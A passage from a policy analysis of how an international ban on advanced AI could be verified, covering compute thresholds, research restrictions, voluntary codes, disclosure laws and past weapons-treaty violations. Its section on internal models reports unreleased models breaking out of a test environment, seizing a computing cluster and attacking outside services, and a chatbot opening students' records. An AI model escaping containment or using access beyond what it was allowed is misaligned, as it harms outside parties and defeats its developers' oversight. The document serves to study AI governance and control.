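The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using fast, low-precision arithmetic, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. People could therefore do small runs in private, while a forbidden run would be "somewhat impractical". Two years is not very long for a patient government, though, so this part of the draft depends heavily on the required compute not falling.

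That is one reason the draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which of this research to forbid and which only to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

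The research rules are the vaguest part of the draft. They apply to work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), so they share the problem with outcome definitions. A biologist who finds a cheaper way to train a protein model may have found a cheaper way to train any model, and could not be sure of the discovery's legal status until the technical body ruled on it. The draft provides for secure reporting of such accidental discoveries. It also cites an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created unless officials decide otherwise. Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research would be harder than checking chips, because it requires finding out what people are thinking about and telling each other.

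Countries that stayed out of the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members, which gives them an incentive to join. They could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too if necessary. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The draft also lets members act against a dangerous project in a country that never signed, with force as a last resort. This is bold because treaties ordinarily bind only the states that accept them.

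### Four sets of limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give numbers are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Two of these four express cluster size in operations per second, which the table converts at 10¹⁵ per H100.

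| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters forbidden above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit at declared sites | 16 H100s |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ FLOP | not given | not given | not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
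| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The strictest training limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest. The proposals also differ in how much computing someone could do without reporting it. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. The 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would take two years.

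According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. The two proposals with the loosest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would have allowed all of these, though any above 10²⁵ would have needed a licence. A developer could have built them openly and legally, so inspectors would have had no secret work to find.

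### How thresholds decay

Any fixed compute limit gets weaker as training methods improve. If methods become g times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor R in

t = ln R / ln g years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g at about six. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of different sizes built with the same methods. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods.

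If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year (g = 6), work that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ in ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family implies a fourfold improvement each year and another implies twentyfold, and the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP |
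|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. Together with a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of methods, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold every year.

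Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's limit at 10²⁴ FLOP partly because this was below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for V3, a model near the state of the art, which left a buffer against better methods. If better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year, a threefold buffer lasts just over seven months. Even if the reduction is only threefold a year, the buffer lasts just a year, so a developer who stayed within the limit could probably now match V3.

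If the sixfold rate continued for three years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 5 × 10²³, which 16 H100s could complete in 11 months. Somebody could therefore reproduce one of this year's Claude models on an unmonitored cluster within about four years. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) calls Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, and notes that one plan would publish better methods on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them is monitored. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more compute.

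That qualification is fair, but it adds only a short delay. At sixfold a year, a model that took ten times as much compute would be only 1.3 years behind on the same path. A better reason for calm is that reproducing today's models is far from building superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

The rate of decay also depends on the ban itself. Methods improve because people work on them, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so restricting chips and research should slow the decay. If a ban cut research effort to 10 per cent, the upper end of Scher's speculative guess, and progress fell in proportion, the yearly gain would fall from a factor of 6 to 6 to the power 0.1, or about 1.2. The drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 26 years instead of 2.6. The strongest argument for the research rules,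 despite their vagueness, is that a compute limit without them provides only a few years' delay.

Research rules can't guarantee that the compute needed will fall slowly, however, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery in a secret laboratory would weaken every threshold at once without anyone else knowing.

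### The cost of lower limits

Governments could lower the limits as methods improve. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can lower them immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

Lower limits soon become very intrusive. To keep pace with a sixfold yearly gain, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, which is below the draft's current reporting threshold. The largest private cluster allowed would have to shrink in the same proportion, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one chip after two. The rules would then begin to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is another reason they want to restrict research.

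Even the initial limits would cover much harmless work. A threshold of 16 H100s would include every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather or simulate galaxies. It would also include military and intelligence data centres unrelated to AI, and their owners would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. The draft allows gentler checks at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that this could look unfair to everybody else.

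A lower threshold also means more organisations to watch. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which many universities, hospitals and investment firms can afford. At that price, a cluster of 10,000 would cost around $300 million, which limits the suspects to governments and large companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and the smaller ones are much harder to find.

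A low limit makes each violation weaker evidence of a dangerous project. Nobody does a 10²⁷ FLOP training run by accident. But a doctoral student who trained a model on 16 chips for two weeks and forgot to report it would have passed 10²² FLOP, and under a literal reading of the draft, the student would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors who spent most of their time on such cases would have less time for the few dangerous projects.

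Scher and colleagues consider phasing in the rules. Governments might register data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. Inspectors would begin with the sites that could do the most harm and are easiest to find, but anyone planning to cheat would have longer to hide the rest.

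## What codes of conduct can and cannot do

No country yet forbids training runs above a fixed size, so most restraint in AI today depends on developers' promises. A developer who breaks one faces only embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers and staff, so the penalty L is small in the condition for when cheating is worthwhile.

### How a code works without penalties

A code can still change what people do. It defines acceptable practice before anyone has a deadline or contract that makes the rule inconvenient. This matters most for insiders, because a company can hide a project from the public but not from the people building it. An uneasy engineer can point to the written rule that the project breaks instead of having only an opinion to set against the manager's. In 2024, for instance, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter against the company's military contracts,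 arguing that they went against Google's own published AI principles. Time magazine reported on the letter that August, and Google kept the contracts.

A code can also help rival companies hold back if the danger they share is large enough to make their race a coordination game. Each company will then hold back as long as it expects the others to, and a public promise may give it enough assurance. But if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking the promise whatever the others do, so signing it changes little.

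Legislators can later turn a code of conduct into law. This is easier than writing a law from scratch, because companies that already claim to follow a rule can hardly call it unworkable.

Outsiders have no right to check whether a signatory is following an ordinary code of conduct, and the signatory can leave at any time. A code also does little about unannounced work. A developer planning a secret project loses almost nothing by signing and may even look trustworthy for having signed.

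### Why Asilomar held

Advocates of self-restraint often point to biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. Western laboratories seem to have complied. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with a requirement for stronger physical barriers in riskier experiments. Many of these experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

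Funding was a major reason scientists followed the rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned the recommendations into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. An academic who ignored them could lose a laboratory. Scientists also wanted to publish, and a published paper has to describe its methods, so it was hard to hide a breach without giving up credit for the work. Complying also required scientists to give up little. The pause lasted about seven months, most experiments could then go ahead with precautions, and the institutes began relaxing the rules within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

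Some researchers still broke the rules. Early in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a carrier molecule that the institutes had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the story came out within months and led to questions in the Senate. This was a small violation by people who broadly accepted the rules, and it came out because many people in the field knew about it and talked.

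Few of these conditions hold for AI. The leading companies get their money from investors and customers, so no grant-giver can withdraw their funding, and they no longer publish many of their methods. They would also give up much more by complying. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

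Asilomar also did nothing to stop states, the most formidable kind of secret developer. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the techniques discussed there.

### Pledges against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it by the launch, including Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis.

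It is hard to find a weapon that this pledge prevented. Most signatories were researchers and civilian technology companies. The large arms manufacturers, which were the most likely to build such weapons, did not sign. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories complied. The pledge may still have made it harder for weapons programmes to recruit AI researchers, but nobody has measured this effect.

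Google itself made a broader promise in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and a colleague explained in a blog post that competition for AI leadership had intensified and that "democracies should lead in AI development". The new principles refer to human oversight and international law, but do not rule out weapons.

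The promise had lasted less than seven years, and Google needed nobody's permission to end it. The change did not strictly break the 2018 pledge, since a company can make weapons that leave the decision to kill with a person, but it removed the sentence that DeepMind's staff could have cited. The episode is mildly encouraging in one respect, because Google changed its published rules, which reporters noticed at once, instead of keeping the list and quietly ignoring it. A company that cares about its reputation may prefer to withdraw a promise openly, which at least warns everyone else.

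### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

In 2026 Anthropic held to a restriction on autonomous weapons despite serious consequences for the company. It had supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused.

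Anthropic's position was narrower than a ban. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic refused this use for the time being, but offered to work with the department on research to make the AI more reliable, which might one day make the use acceptable. The department had not accepted the offer.

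The department said that it had no intention of taking humans out of targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be about what each side meant by "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson complained that the legal wording in the department's proposed compromise would let the department disregard the safeguards whenever it chose. A promise about autonomous weapons has little effect if the customer decides which weapons are autonomous. Even people who favour limits disagree about what the word covers. Amodei describes the weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous, while Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, calls the Ukrainian drones that hit Russian data centres autonomous weapons.

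In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down, finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

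The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

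Whatever the courts finally decide, the Pentagon could still get AI after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. In May the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). One supplier's code can deny a government the best product for a while, and it can start a public argument, as Anthropic's did. But nearly all the capable suppliers would have to refuse together to deny the government the capability.

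The penalty also fell on the company that kept its promise. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other suppliers will have noticed. A government that wanted to develop such weapons in secret could apply the same pressure with less publicity, because its contracts and networks would be classified. The supplier's staff might not know how the government was using the model.

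### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, a voluntary agreement with the same administration. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

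*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. Each company should monitor its most advanced models, both during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of the board of directors receives their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

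The Accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The wording on the board is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

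These promises are more concrete than those in the 2018 weapons pledge, and anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. An on-site auditor is also the closest any of these codes comes to a right of inspection. But the company hires and pays the auditor, and the findings go to its own board. A company that hid a project from the auditor would break a commitment that President Trump calls "morally binding", but it would face no legal penalty for doing so.

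The Accord might still lead to something stronger. Its text accepts that the measures may eventually belong in law, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this reference vague. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility", which sounds more like an end point.

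Mahmood complains that the Accord omits autonomous weapons and rogue AI agents that could launch cyberattacks, and that it compels nobody to do anything. The complaint about agents is overstated, because the companies promised to stop their models from hacking into systems unexpectedly. Mahmood is right about weapons, but their omission is unsurprising. A government is unlikely to sponsor a code that forbids what it wants to buy, and the administration had spent most of the year punishing a supplier for trying to restrict use in autonomous weapons.

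Mahmood also suspects that companies that want to cut loss-making investment could use the Accord as cover. If so, they would have a reason to comply with it, at least until the investment becomes profitable.

### Models that stay inside the company

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models internal.

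Keeping models private is secrecy, but mostly not covert development, because in most places outsiders are not yet entitled to know what models a company has. The practice would still make a ban harder to verify. If companies already keep their best systems private for months, outsiders can infer very little from the absence of a new product about whether work has stopped.

An unreleased model can also affect people outside the company that built it. In an August report on automated AI research, the Washington think tank IFP describes how several unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP also warns that automating AI research could widen the gap between internal and public models, concentrating economic power, hacking ability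 or persuasive power in one company.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, adds that OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside found out. August, an AI auditor, also gives a smaller example from a university, where a chatbot meant to answer general questions had begun opening students' personal records. Nobody at the university was hiding the fault, but the engineers fixed it without making an official record, and August learned of it only because the university had chosen to commission an audit. If honest organisations lose track of their near misses this easily, an auditor will often be unable to tell concealment from poor record-keeping.

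August proposes that the law require developers to register advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. Of these requirements, admitting auditors would do the most to counter secret development. Registration before deployment would not cover a model that its developer never intends to deploy.

Anthropic has voluntarily slowed some of its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 30 essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after finishing each new frontier model before using it for research that makes AI more capable.

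The 14-day wait is the most interesting of these because it restricts how a company uses a model internally, which few codes have tried to do. But all three are one company's promises about its own conduct, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Pausing releases may even increase secrecy, since the public sees fewer of the company's models while it keeps making better ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

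### When promises become duties

Two laws now require developers to disclose some of what they used to share voluntarily. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, builds on the safety frameworks that leading companies had been publishing since 2023. It requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and it prohibits them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duties also apply to companies that refuse to sign.

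| | White House Accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | signatories' frontier models | trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Models used only internally | covered during training | covered by risk assessments | mostly outside |
| Who receives the findings | the company's board | California's emergency services office | the European Commission |
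| Largest penalty | none | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so rivals and the public don't see them, and officials depend on the company to write them honestly. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

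The law's reach depends on its definition of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Kaplan is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, most of them don't qualify. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report losing control of a model if it causes death or injury. A break-in at another company, like the one in July, would probably be reportable only under a separate rule about models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

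The European rules have a lower compute threshold and much larger fines, and the Commission can demand documents and access to a model to test it. But the duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a model that its maker uses purely for internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could argue that it is exempt, though lawyers could dispute this if the research fed into a product. No court has settled the point.

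IFP wants Congress to pass a national transparency law covering the automation of AI research, with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. That would close some of these gaps for American companies. Existing laws also leave gaps for government programmes. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the European Act does not apply to AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

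## How past bans fared against secret weapons programmes

Today's AI laws largely exempt military programmes, so restraining them would take an agreement between states. States have used treaties to limit other weapons for a century or more. In the worst known breach of such a treaty, a government hid a huge weapons programme for about fifteen years before outsiders understood its size. Several other agreements have kept the weapons they cover much rarer than experts expected.

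### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or keep germ weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has never had inspectors. Members are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting one another. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and think this reliance on self-reporting undermined the convention.

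The Soviet leadership decided to build biological weapons before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the decision to a secret decree of 1971. Another decree followed in 1973, and in April 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Biopreparat did weapons research but also made vaccines and antibiotics, which gave its laboratories an innocent explanation. Including the military institutes and the laboratories under other ministries, about 65,000 people worked on germ weapons at 40 to 50 sites.

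Most recruits thought they were joining ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. At the next level of clearance, officials told them they were defending the country against an aggressive American programme. They did not learn that the weapons were for attack until the third level, and few knew everything that went on in their own institute.

The Soviet example counts against the common argument that a large AI project would be hard to hide because too many people would know about it. However, the Soviet Union was a police state in which the KGB watched the staff and no newspaper could have printed the story.

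Scientific ambition was part of the motive for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for modern genetics only as a weapon. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

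Soviet suspicion of the United States also mattered. President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, and the Americans destroyed their stocks in front of reporters. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg think Moscow may have greatly expanded its anthrax production because it wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

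It is hard to know whether Soviet leaders sincerely believed that the Americans still had a secret programme. The documents are still secret, and the KGB had an obvious reason to tell uneasy scientists that the enemy had one too. But if the fear was real, the lack of inspections harmed both sides, since Moscow also had no systematic way to check that the Americans had stopped.

The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme was unknown until two senior officials defected, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Until then, British and American analysts had assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and described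 the whole programme. Even then, one of the American scientists who questioned him dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy".

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in January 1992 and promised to end it. Whether he succeeded is uncertain, because Russia has never let outsiders into its main military biological institutes.

### What outsiders could see

Iraq's programme was much smaller, with about 500 people. Saddam Hussein wanted germ weapons to deter Israel and Iran, and by January 1991 his forces had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but did not ratify it until later that year. Smithson compares what was visible of each programme and when.

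| Site or event | What outsiders had | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island | aerial images from 1957 | a 1965 American report declined to call it a germ-weapons site; a 1986 one called it a "candidate" |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | accounts from four informants by March 1980 | Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the argument lasted into the 1990s |
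| Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk | images of the buildings | the storage bunkers were recognisable, but the other buildings gave little sign of what was inside |
| Salman Pak, Iraq | identified as a biological research site in 1989 | correct |
| Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ factory, built in 1988 | an isolated, heavily guarded site in the desert | not recognised before the 1991 war |
| Al Daura, Iraq | a known vaccine plant with little security | not suspected |

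Smithson treats the 1991 bombing of Iraq as a test of what Western intelligence knew about the country's germ weapons programme. Coalition aircraft hit Salman Pak but missed Al Hakam and Al Daura. They also destroyed a baby-milk factory that had no part in the programme and bombed 19 storage bunkers, none of which held the weapons. Analysts had looked for fences, guard towers and heavy ventilation. These signs led them to some of the right places but could not reveal a weapons line inside an ordinary vaccine plant.

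Inspectors did better in Iraq. After the war, the United Nations created UNSCOM to find and destroy the country's banned weapons. Iraq secretly blew up its germ weapons, kept much of the equipment and said that its Al Hakam plant made pesticide and animal feed. Its scientists had to sign a paper accepting execution if they talked. But UNSCOM could visit sites, question staff, study photographs from American spy planes and compare Iraq's story with its foreign suppliers' records. A British company, for instance, had sold Iraq's health ministry about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than hospitals could use.

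In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germ-warfare agents. Smithson credits the inspectors with exposing the programme. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the defection of Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, who had overseen it. The dates give both accounts some support, because Kamal fled to Jordan on 7 August, after Iraq had admitted production but before it admitted filling weapons. Either way, exposing the programme took four years of unusually intrusive inspections in a defeated country under sanctions. Few governments would accept such inspections voluntarily.

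Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors checked the materials and buildings that Iraq had declared, but the secret work went on elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq came very close to a bomb before the 1991 war. After the war, UN teams dismantled the programme, and the IAEA drew up stricter rules that give inspectors more information and faster access. About 140 countries have accepted these rules.

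Intelligence agencies had missed most of what Iraq was doing before 1991, but in 2002 they overestimated it. An American estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's germ weapons programme was active and larger than before. Its claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories rested on one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no such laboratories and no active programme.

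### Agreements that mostly held

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The superpowers protected allies that did not build nuclear weapons, exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment, and a country caught cheating risked sanctions or attack.

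Only one of the nine nuclear-armed states, North Korea, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated and built a bomb. Five of the others had tested a bomb before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The IAEA detected undeclared plutonium work in North Korea in the early 1990s, more than a decade before the country's first test, so detection came in time but the response failed. Iraq, Libya, Romania and Iran also did forbidden work in secret, but none is known to have built a bomb. An exile group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret facilities in 2002.

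Robichaud compares the nuclear treaty in its early years to a white picket fence and thinks that "a careful cheater is likely to succeed given enough patience." The ban has not stopped all secret nuclear work, but it has helped to make success rare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors. They watched eight countries destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States finished the last of its stock in July 2023. A member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory, which the accused country may not refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing. Syria joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal and used chemical weapons again. The inspectors have been very good at verifying the destruction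 of declared weapons but less good at finding what a determined government hid.

Limits on missiles needed even less cooperation at first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and neither sent inspectors. Each counted the other's silos with its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. In 1987 they agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched them destroy nearly 2,700.

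These agreements eventually ended. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. In 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. Still, nobody discovered a hidden missile force close to the scale of Biopreparat.

People draw opposite lessons from this history. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and criticises Washington for observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. An analysis on the national security website War on the Rocks argues that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Biopreparat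 fits the pessimistic view very well. But the Soviet Union also gave up an entire class of working missiles and let Americans watch, so hostility alone cannot explain the failures.

### The programmes nobody found

Any count of past violations leaves out those that remain secret. If outsiders had a 5 per cent chance each year of uncovering a given programme, about 46 per cent of programmes would still be hidden after fifteen years. Historians would know only about the rest and might conclude that violators usually get caught.

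A secret store of nuclear weapons could go undetected. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimates that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them, and that satellites would probably not find it. According to the report, the surest way to find such a store is through an informant. The Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for many more years if Pasechnik and Alibekov had not defected.

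The record also lacks cases that would make bans look better, because a government that considers a secret programme but drops the idea for fear of discovery leaves little evidence. Nobody knows whether these missing cases outnumber the missing cases that would make bans look worse. It is therefore risky to calculate a success rate from past treaties and apply it to AI, and more useful to ask why some weapons were so much easier to check than others.

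### Access that reassures and exposes

Rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though both could save money and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect it. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the fact that inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating can usually see other things too, such as where a country is weak and how best to attack it.

They express this in a mathematical model. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and the other monitors it and rewards it for holding back. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The effort costs k, the finished weapon would be worth G to the cheat, and S is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the state keeps its promise when

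[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

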